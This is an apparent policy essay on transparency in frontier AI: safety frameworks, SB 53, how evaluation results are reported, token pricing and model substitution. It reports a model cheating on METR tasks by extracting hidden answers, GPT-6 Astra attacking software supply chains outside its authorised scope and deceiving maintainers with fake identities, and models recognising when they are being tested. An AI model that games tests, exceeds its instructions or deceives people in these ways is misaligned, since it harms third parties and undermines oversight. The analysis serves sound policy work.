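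Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and point out that the footnote on competitors had always made the pledge conditional. They criticise the company for letting people believe the pledge was firmer. On balance, they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Zvi is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

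Honesty about a weak promise is better than a false impression of a strong one, but outsiders can no longer show that Anthropic should have stopped, because the new policy no longer commits it to stopping when the risk is unacceptable. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but doesn't require it to. Outsiders can still show that Anthropic has broken the policy if it goes more than six months without publishing a report on its models' risks, or if it weakens its existing protections against biological weapons. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

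California's deadline for explaining changes may not have applied. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The state therefore probably could not directly enforce the pledge that attracted the most public attention, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers what Anthropic says about its voluntary policy. Developers with two frameworks should state at the top of each which promises are legally binding.

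### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking but still released it, with restrictions. A good framework would have let readers predict roughly this outcome.

In the 2025 version of its safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds. It described in detail how it would secure models at the next level down, High, but not models at Critical. It aimed to prevent misuse partly by restricting access to vetted users. If this wording still applied in 2026, readers could have expected some kind of halt, followed by restricted access to the hacking capabilities. But they couldn't have worked out which safeguards would allow OpenAI to end the halt and release the model, because it had not specified them.

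The word "development" is also unclear. It could cover further training of the same model, work on its successors, or the release of a finished model. OpenAI paused some training and delayed some larger runs before the launch, but outsiders can't tell from the reasons it gave whether either was the halt the framework called for.

The threshold could apply either to a model with its safeguards off or to the version that customers can buy. In the first case, OpenAI would be selling access to a Critical model and would need to show that its safeguards hold. In the second, the customers' version may not be Critical, and OpenAI would need to show that customers can't access the dangerous capabilities. The first reading is safer for third parties, because a jailbreak or theft of the model could expose capabilities that the safeguards block.

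OpenAI may well have made the right decision about Astra. The model's classification and restrictions were public, which many companies' frameworks would not have guaranteed. But a water utility preparing for such a model needed to know in advance who would get the hacking capabilities, after which tests, and how much warning everyone else would have. A promise to halt, with no conditions for starting again, didn't provide that information.

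### Do penalties reward vague frameworks?

California and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which may discourage precise promises. Suppose a developer has 20 testable rules and a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking each one. It should expect one violation a year (20 × 0.05 = 1), while a more dangerous competitor that promises only to act "as appropriate" can expect none.

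In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The argument is plausible and the delay was harmless, but outsiders learned of the lapse only because the rule set a specific deadline and Anthropic chose to report missing it. Under a law that fines such lapses, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to remove the specific deadline.

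Fines can't be the main cause of vagueness, however, because the companies in the study wrote their frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and their median score was only 18%. California's penalties also depend on how serious the violation is, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, so a three-day delay may bring only a small fine. The objection is still partly right, because companies have another reason to write "may" instead of "will" if the law penalizes them for breaking commitments but lets them publish meaningless ones.

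The most direct way to prevent vague frameworks is to set minimum contents, so that publishing a vague one is a violation. California may adopt this approach. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The usual objection is that detailed requirements soon go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

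Legislators could avoid much of this problem by specifying what each rule must include and letting the developer fill in the details. For each catastrophic risk, a developer would have to name a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision-maker, and list any exceptions. The developer could choose a lax threshold, but customers, journalists and officials could compare that threshold with those of other companies.

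A common template would make that comparison easier, as it does for clearing houses, and would show where a developer had no answer. The peer ceiling suggests companies could fill in many rows with wording a competitor already uses. They would have to write others from scratch, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Templates can encourage boilerplate, so the instructions should require a number or a named test where possible, and a reason where neither is possible.

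Regulators can update guidance more quickly than legislators can amend a statute. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice. The first of the law's ten subjects requires developers to describe how they use recognised standards, so a good standard for writing thresholds would force each of them to address it. Guidance could also explain that the state will treat minor lapses leniently if developers report them promptly and correct them.

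Rules on minimum contents have to come first, because a template or guidance will achieve little if developers can leave the difficult parts blank without consequences. Those rules should also treat honest mistakes leniently. Otherwise, developers will meet the minimum with the loosest thresholds they can defend, to avoid crossing one by accident.

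## Risk information: how evaluation results should be reported

A capability threshold helps outsiders only if they can tell whether a model has crossed it, which requires test results and enough detail about each test to interpret them. For example, a model that breaks into 30% of the networks in a hacking test may be weak, or its testers may have stopped every attempt after ten minutes.

### Ten facts behind a score

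To interpret an evaluation result, a reader needs to know:

1. the harm that the test is about;
2. the tasks, and how the testers chose them;
3. the exact version of the model;
4. how hard the testers tried to bring out the capability, including the tools, time and money they allowed for each attempt;
5. which safeguards were on;
6. how many times they ran the test, and which runs they left out;
7. the statistical uncertainty;
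8. how well people with stated skills do on the same tasks;
9. who ran the test, and on what terms;
10. what result would have crossed the developer's threshold.

A test's result can depend on the budget for each attempt. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a well-defended simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped each run at $200, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures, and the model would have looked much safer. AISI had earlier found that raising the limit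 on computing power changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

The result also depends on the defences the model faced. AISI's network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. A hospital that knows this can infer that staff monitoring its network at night might still stop such an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned them not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

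A reporting standard already exists for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, comes with a three-page template and asks developers to explain what they tested, how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. The last of these is easy to overlook. For example, a developer can publish fifty scores without saying which of them could have stopped the release.

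### How METR scored a model that cheated

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It uses the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

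The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
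| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not a reliable measurement |

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, so its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10 and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the testers leave out the four cheating attempts, the rate is 3 out of 6 and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

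METR's usual method is the best of the three for a customer who wants honest work. Counting cheating as success probably overstates what the model can do, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that it could do nearly seven weeks of work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

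A headline that gave only one of these numbers would leave out that METR considers none of them robust. METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon alone could not have shown whether the model met the threshold, because OpenAI's 2025 framework defined its numerical threshold for AI research by the speed of AI progress, not the length of tasks.

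METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR wrote that this review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What 29.2% means

AISI's September 2026 result for GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because it is a single precise figure that looks easy to understand. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the even older GPT-5.5.

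*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which put each model in a simulated hacking contest where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions named a target, but in the worst runs Astra instead tried to slip malicious code into public software that the target seemed to use. In real life, this could have harmed anyone who installed the software. Sometimes Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's maintainers. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks reached no real people.

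GPT-6 Astra attacked strangers in 29% of cases in AISI's tests, but reporting that figure without the test conditions would be misleading. AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary use. AISI also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, so the result describes the model rather than the product customers can buy. However, runs often ended while Astra was still trying to open an account under a false name, and with a larger budget it might have completed more attacks.

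The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The standard version listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which did not include the public internet. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%) in the ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst in early testing. Someone who combined Help Net Security's headline with the 29.2% figure might think that Astra broke an explicit ban that often. The article explains the difference, but many people read only the headline.

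The number of runs gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. AISI used 90 scenarios to measure behaviour across the full range and ran each five times. If the 29.2% comes from 450 independent runs, its standard error is

√(0.292 × 0.708 ÷ 450) ≈ 2.1 percentage points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 33%. But runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If all five always ended the same way, there would be only 90 independent results, and the interval would be about 20% to 39%. Even then, the gap between Astra and Sol would be too large to put down to chance.

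The reason for the gap is less clear. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, so it might behave better when it thinks real people could suffer. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. Souly and colleagues think its behaviour is concerning even if awareness of the simulation explains part of it.

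OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in Astra's system card that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Astra also did better in the company's simulation on internal coding tasks. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results can be correct, because OpenAI's simulation used coding work and AISI's used hacking contests in which a model had run out of legitimate options. A customer who wants help with routine programming should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, while a maintainer of public software has more reason to worry about AISI's.

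The results of AISI's improved test also came late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch. The September 3 system card included results from an earlier version of the test, which used a less realistic simulation. AISI published the new results on September 28.

### What California requires

SB 53 leaves most of these details to the developer. California requires a transparency report before or at the moment when a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include:

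- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

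As the law is written, a developer could meet much of this duty with three sentences: "We assessed the model for hacking risk under our framework. It did not cross our threshold. One outside company took part in the tests." Readers would learn nothing about the tasks, the budget, the number of runs or the safeguards. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

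Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. This rule is useful, but it covers only what a developer removes from a document. If a developer never included the number of runs, the rule doesn't require it to explain why.

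Legislators could fix this without prescribing any tests by requiring developers to report the ten facts for each result they rely on to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This would keep the burden small, because developers would not have to document every score in their advertising this way. They could withhold details that could help an attacker and give the reason.

### Reading GPT-6 Astra's system card

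OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains far more than California's minimum. The table sets some of its contents against the list.

| Fact | What OpenAI tells readers |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One set consists of conversations like difficult ones from real use, built around cases that existing models handled badly |
| Version | Figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released |
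| Safeguards | Off in the main tests of unsafe requests, but protections for minors are on in the tests for users under 18 |
| Uncertainty | Results for a fixed set of jailbreaks have 95% confidence intervals |
| Tester | OpenAI ran many of the tests, and worked with the security company Gray Swan on prompt injection |
| Threshold | A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" |

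The threshold is the weakest entry because OpenAI doesn't define how many systems count as "many", so readers can't work out how close a model below the threshold came to reaching it. Two days before the release, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations before it placed Astra at Critical. An outsider couldn't check that judgement without knowing which result led OpenAI to change its assessment.

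Some of the comparisons are also biased in favour of the new model. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with prompts from attacker models that it had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Those older models were bound to score poorly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's high score more convincing. But the size of its lead partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. Jailbreaks that weren't designed to defeat a particular model would allow a fairer comparison.

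Percentages close to 100 need particular care. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

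1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%.

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. OpenAI deals with the problem better in another test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. For that test, the card also shows how results change as attackers get more attempts.

OpenAI also deserves credit for disclosing corrections. On September 22 it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It has also retired two older prompt injection tests, explaining that recent models had nearly reached the maximum score.

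The exact version tested affects what a result means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A water utility could learn from a hacking score for Mythos what the underlying model could do, while the same test on Fable would mainly measure the safeguards.

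Many findings also depend on comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This sensibly avoids repeating every test, but a mistake in the older assessment would carry over to the newer one. Developers should link to the original result and state how old it is.

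### Late cards and falling scores

In 2025 readers often had to wait for a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Since January 2026 California has required developers to publish at least the transparency report by the time they deploy a model, so a delay like Google's would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold.

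That settles when developers must publish, but not how much they must disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of using them. Its December 2025 edition put the average at about 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had added new indicators and new companies, so the fall does not mean that every company had become more secretive. The range of scores within the 2025 edition is better evidence. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that most companies could disclose much more than they do.

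The index also covers more than risk, so a developer could gain points by disclosing facts about its training data without helping a hospital understand a hacking test. STREAM is the better template for judging individual evaluations, and its approach could extend to tests for hacking and for agents that exceed their instructions. Reports on those tests would need some different details, such as which defences were running and what the agent's instructions allowed.

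### Models that nobody outside can use

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. SB 53 did not require a transparency report, because OpenAI had not deployed the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, excluding access given to outside testers mainly for evaluation.

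Shelving a model may have been the safest choice, and the law shouldn't punish it. But a shelved model could still cause harm, because its developer may keep using it for research and thieves might steal it. Outsiders would want to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, under what conditions, and whether OpenAI still uses it.

They would also want to know what changed before the next release. In the passages of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra. If system cards compare only released models, they omit failed versions and any evidence from those versions that a problem was getting worse.

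A better law would require a short public notice when a model crosses a threshold or fails a safety test that the developer's framework requires before release. The developer would name the threshold or test, give the result, and state whether it was still using the model. The duty should depend on the result, not on a decision to shelve the model, because a developer could otherwise avoid the notice by calling that decision commercial or by never formally cancelling the release.

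A drawback of this rule is that developers might run fewer tests to avoid embarrassing results. The framework would therefore have to specify the tests in advance, and the developer would have to explain any it skipped. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical status on September 1, two days before the release began, which shows that a developer can disclose such a result before customers have access. But two days gives third parties very little time to prepare.

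The same problem lasts longer for models in internal use. The Astra system card describes OpenAI's internal safeguards for the model, including monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. This account is helpful, but OpenAI published it only when the model came out. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of internal-use risks earlier, but must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

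Anthropic has voluntarily published one measure of what its models do inside the company. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Publishing this figure regularly could warn outsiders that humans are doing less of the work on new models. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the figure doesn't show how often Claude makes dangerous mistakes. Anthropic could improve the measure by having people rate a random sample of the same work and publishing how often they disagreed with Claude.

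The October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving federal officials a closer look at the practice (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal and Anthropic's index cover how much AI contributes to research, while California's summaries cover catastrophic risk. Officials need both. For example, if a developer says its risk is low because people review all important changes, a sharp rise in AI-led work would give officials a reason to ask whether that is still true.

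A quarterly statement could give the number of a company's internal models above each capability threshold, the safeguards on them, and the share of AI-led work that a person reviewed. The public doesn't need every detail of the company's research, and this information wouldn't reveal how to build a model.

### Comparing predictions with results

AI developers could adapt the back-tests that clearing houses run on their margin models. Before each quarter, a developer would publish a few predictions, and afterwards it would publish what happened.

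| Measure | Prediction | Result to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failures | Successful jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Attempts, estimated successes and the most serious case |
| Agents exceeding instructions | Out-of-scope actions per 100,000 tasks | Tasks, actions and the most serious case |
| Missed sabotage | Share of planted sabotage that monitors will miss | Number planted and number missed |
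| Capability forecasts | The next model's score on a fixed test | Its actual score with the same tools and budget |

Suppose a developer predicts 20 successful jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts, and its monitors find 40. The monitors may have missed some, so an outside team secretly carries out 100 successful jailbreaks. If the monitors detect 80 of these, their detection rate is 80%, and the best estimate of the real total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The developer underestimated the failures by a factor of 2.5 and should explain why before using the same prediction method for the next model.

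The estimate is accurate only if the planted attacks are as hard to detect as real ones. Skilled criminals may be harder to detect than the outside team, in which case the real number is above 50. The developer should therefore publish the detection rate alongside the total, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on it.

A developer could also game the measure by predicting 500 failures and then reporting 50 as a success. Publishing the prediction beforehand would discourage this, because customers would see the high prediction while deciding whether to buy. Readers should treat a large error in either direction as a sign that the developer doesn't understand its safeguards.

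Estimates of rare failures are harder to test this way. If the developer correctly expects an average of two serious failures per quarter, and they occur independently, it will still see four or more in about 14% of quarters. One bad quarter would therefore be only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, and catastrophes are too rare to check this way at all.

### Why figures are hard to compare

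Testers define cheating differently. METR's definition includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. AISI counts out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions taken to achieve the goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests. If METR published a rate of 20% for the same model, readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the definitions and how much from the tasks.

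The quarterly measures are also hard to compare between companies with different customers. A company that sells mainly to programmers will see different attacks from one with hundreds of millions of casual users. If the first reports 10 jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts and the second reports 30, the second may still have better safeguards, because its attackers may be more skilled or persistent. Using the same set of planted attacks at every company would allow a fairer comparison.

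Even figures from one company don't stay comparable for long. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders, data and tests change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. Rerunning old models on each new test makes scores easier to compare, and OpenAI sometimes does this.

Models' awareness of being tested may be the hardest obstacle. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi. A model that notices a test might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A lower rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean a safer model or one that is better at recognising tests. Developers can partly address this by comparing test results with behaviour in real use, provided their monitors still catch what the model does there.

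## Prices, access terms and changes to the service

Customers also need to know what a model will cost and whether the developer can change it after they have built a product on it. Principle 23 asks clearing houses to publish their discount policies and comparable fees for each service. New Zealand's financial regulators, the RBNZ and FMA, made this binding in *FMI Standard 23* (2024), along with a duty to explain "other material costs".

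The last requirement matters because a clearing member's largest cost may be the cash it has to leave with the clearing house as margin, not the fee. Models sold by the token have a similar problem, because their price lists give the price of a million tokens but not the number of tokens a job will take.

### Why a list price is not a cost

A customer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it set the list price 20% below that of Claude Opus 5 and said the new model cost 40% less to run. If the second figure refers to customers' bills, and both hold for the same work, then the number of tokens, as a share of what Opus 5 used, is

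0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75.

Opus 5.5 must therefore use about 25% fewer tokens. But not every customer will save 40%. A law firm that submits a 100,000-token contract and gets a short answer pays mostly for input, which a more concise model can't shorten, so its bill may fall by little more than 20%.

Differences in token use can outweigh large differences in price. Claude Opus 4.5 has an effort setting that controls how much work it puts into a task. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched the best coding score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. Anthropic could therefore have charged about four times as much per output token for Opus 4.5 as for Sonnet 4.5 (1 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2) without making the output for that work more expensive. At high effort, Opus 4.5 scored 4.3 points above Sonnet 4.5 and used 48% fewer tokens. Because token use varies with effort,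 a cost figure is of little use without the effort setting.

Failed attempts also cost money. In this invented example, Model Y's list price is two and a half times as high, but it costs a third less per completed task.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $25 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| Attempts that succeed | 80% | 90% |
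| Cost per success | $0.25 | $0.17 |

### Tokens that customers can't see

Much of the variation comes from a model's chain of thought. Most large developers charge customers for all of this reasoning but show them only a summary, partly so that competitors can't train their own models on the full text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens".

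*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, puts hidden tokens at 5 to 50 times the visible ones. At $15 per million tokens, an answer with 500 visible tokens would cost between 4.5 and 38 cents. Some developers let customers cap the reasoning tokens for each request. At the same price, a cap of 1,024 tokens limits the cost of hidden tokens to about 1.5 cents per request, but it doesn't limit the total cost of an agent that makes thousands of requests. Customers also can't fully rely on their own records. If they cancel a response halfway through, they may never receive the final token count, so their total can be lower than an accurate bill.

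A token is not a fixed unit. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Damascus", which could count as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") or as four. Models split text differently, so prices per million tokens aren't strictly comparable between developers. If a new model has the same list price as the old one but splits the same text into 20% more tokens, customers pay 20% more for that text.

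Large customers may pay less than the list price because they negotiate discounts, which both sides usually keep confidential. Publishing every deal could help a handful of developers match one another's prices. Under Principle 23, developers would avoid this by disclosing their discount policy rather than individual deals. A developer could state how much a customer has to spend to qualify, how large the discounts are, and whether everyone who qualifies is offered the same terms.

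The closest thing to a comparable fee would be the total bill for a fixed set of tasks, such as summarising a long contract or repairing software. For each effort setting, developers would report the typical bill, a high bill (say, one that only one attempt in twenty exceeds) and the share of tasks completed. Developers might tune their models to do these tasks cheaply, so whoever maintains the set would have to replace some tasks every year. Buyers would learn more from even an imperfect set than from the price per token.

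### Can customers check the bill?

Customers generally have to trust the developer's count of hidden reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) concludes that disclosing all the hidden steps is impractical because there are too many and they could expose trade secrets.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that keeps most of the reasoning confidential. The developer turns every hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, using software chosen by the auditor, and sends the auditor a single code computed from all the fingerprints. If the developer later alters a fingerprint, the code no longer matches. A customer who doubts a bill picks some tokens at random, and the auditor checks that their fingerprints fit the code. The developer could still have padded the reasoning with filler, so the audit also estimates whether the sampled passages are relevant to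 the answer.

In experiments on reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. If audits were independent, five of them would detect padding at that 10% level at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.599⁵). Even a weak test could therefore deter a developer from routinely padding its bills, provided the test rarely flagged honest developers. But the audit needs the developer's cooperation, and *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that dishonest providers could evade both this audit and two other published methods.

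Artola Velasco and colleagues would rather remove the motive to misreport. They prove that a provider stops gaining from misreporting how it split a text into tokens only if the price depends on the number of characters. "Damascus" would then cost the same however the model split it. Providers could keep their average profit margin, although the margin would vary from token to token. This is an elegant solution for visible text, but customers can't count the characters or the tokens in hidden reasoning.

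This research shows that overcharging would be possible and hard to detect, but it doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has done it. A sensible rule would require an independent auditor to compare a sample of bills with the developer's computing records, and the developer to publish the error rate and the refunds it paid.

### Can customers check which model answered?

Sellers also have a motive to deliver a cheaper model than the customer ordered. *KBF* (2026), a study of one method for detecting such substitution, covered 16 commercial services whose input prices ranged from $0.05 to $5 per million tokens in March 2026.

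The clearest evidence of a problem comes from unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models without the developer's permission. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They compared three of them with the official services, testing 24 model offerings in all. Eleven (46%) failed a fingerprint test, which checks whether a model's answers to chosen questions match those of the model named. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

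A failed fingerprint test is evidence that a reseller substituted another model, but it isn't proof. Three resellers also can't represent the whole market. The researchers used the developers' own services as the standard of comparison, so the study couldn't detect whether developers substitute models themselves. It still shows why a hospital's software supplier should disclose where it buys its model.

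A subtler substitution is to serve a compressed copy of the right model, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to detect such copies of openly available models in several ways:

- They trained software to tell the original's writing from the copy's. It was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% for entirely different models.
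- They compared the statistical pattern of many answers. If only a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test did no better than chance.
- They ran standard benchmarks. Most scores were too close to separate the copy from the original reliably.
- They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. This was the most sensitive of the software tests, but the customer needs a copy of the original to compare with, and developers don't hand out copies of models like GPT-6 Astra.

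Many customers may lose little from a switch to a compressed model if benchmarks show no difference between it and the original. But compression can change a model's behavior in ways that benchmarks miss. The safety results in the system card come from tests of the original, so they may not hold for the compressed version.

Honest providers also make substitution harder to detect, because their undocumented settings and default instructions change a model's answers, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. Its method looks for individual answers that are unusual for the claimed model instead of a general shift. In the company's own tests, it detected substitution when only a small share of requests was affected.

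Methods that involve the developer can give stronger evidence. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an auditor prepare each model in advance so that its reasoning summaries slightly favoured a secret set of words. The auditor could later check a summary for that pattern, but this confirms only which model wrote the summary, and a different model may have written the answer. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which model is running. With a small model handling 64 requests at once, the hardware reduced output by less than 3%. The reduction could differ for a frontier model, and developers would have to agree to use the hardware.

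### Access limits, retirements and silent updates

A deployer also takes the risk that the service will change. The Reserve Bank of Australia requires clearing houses to have a fully disclosed process for proposing and making rule changes and informing members of them. AI developers have given customers anything from months of warning to none before changing a service.

OpenAI gave two days' notice of the limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions. Nobody lost a function they already used, so the short notice did little harm to most customers. But a security company that had planned to test its clients' networks with the full model was worse off. It needed to know who could qualify for access and how long approval would take.

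Access limits can also change which model answers. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, when the security filters on Opus 5 flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers it by default. Anthropic announced this substitution, but a business that uses those apps for security work should also be able to see which model wrote each answer.

When a developer retires a model, companies that built products on it can be forced to rebuild and retest them. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers after they protested. Sixty days is enough time to replace the model behind a shopping assistant, but it may be too little for a hospital that has to test every new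 version on past cases before using it on patients.

Silent updates are harder to manage because the model's name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Developers often let business customers stay on a version identified by its date, which protects them from silent updates until the developer retires that version.

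If a developer announces a security fix in advance, attackers have time to exploit the gap first. Developers should therefore announce ordinary changes in advance, but make urgent ones immediately and describe them soon afterwards. They should also state in their terms which changes count as urgent, because otherwise they could call any change urgent.

### OpenAI's reversal on Cursor

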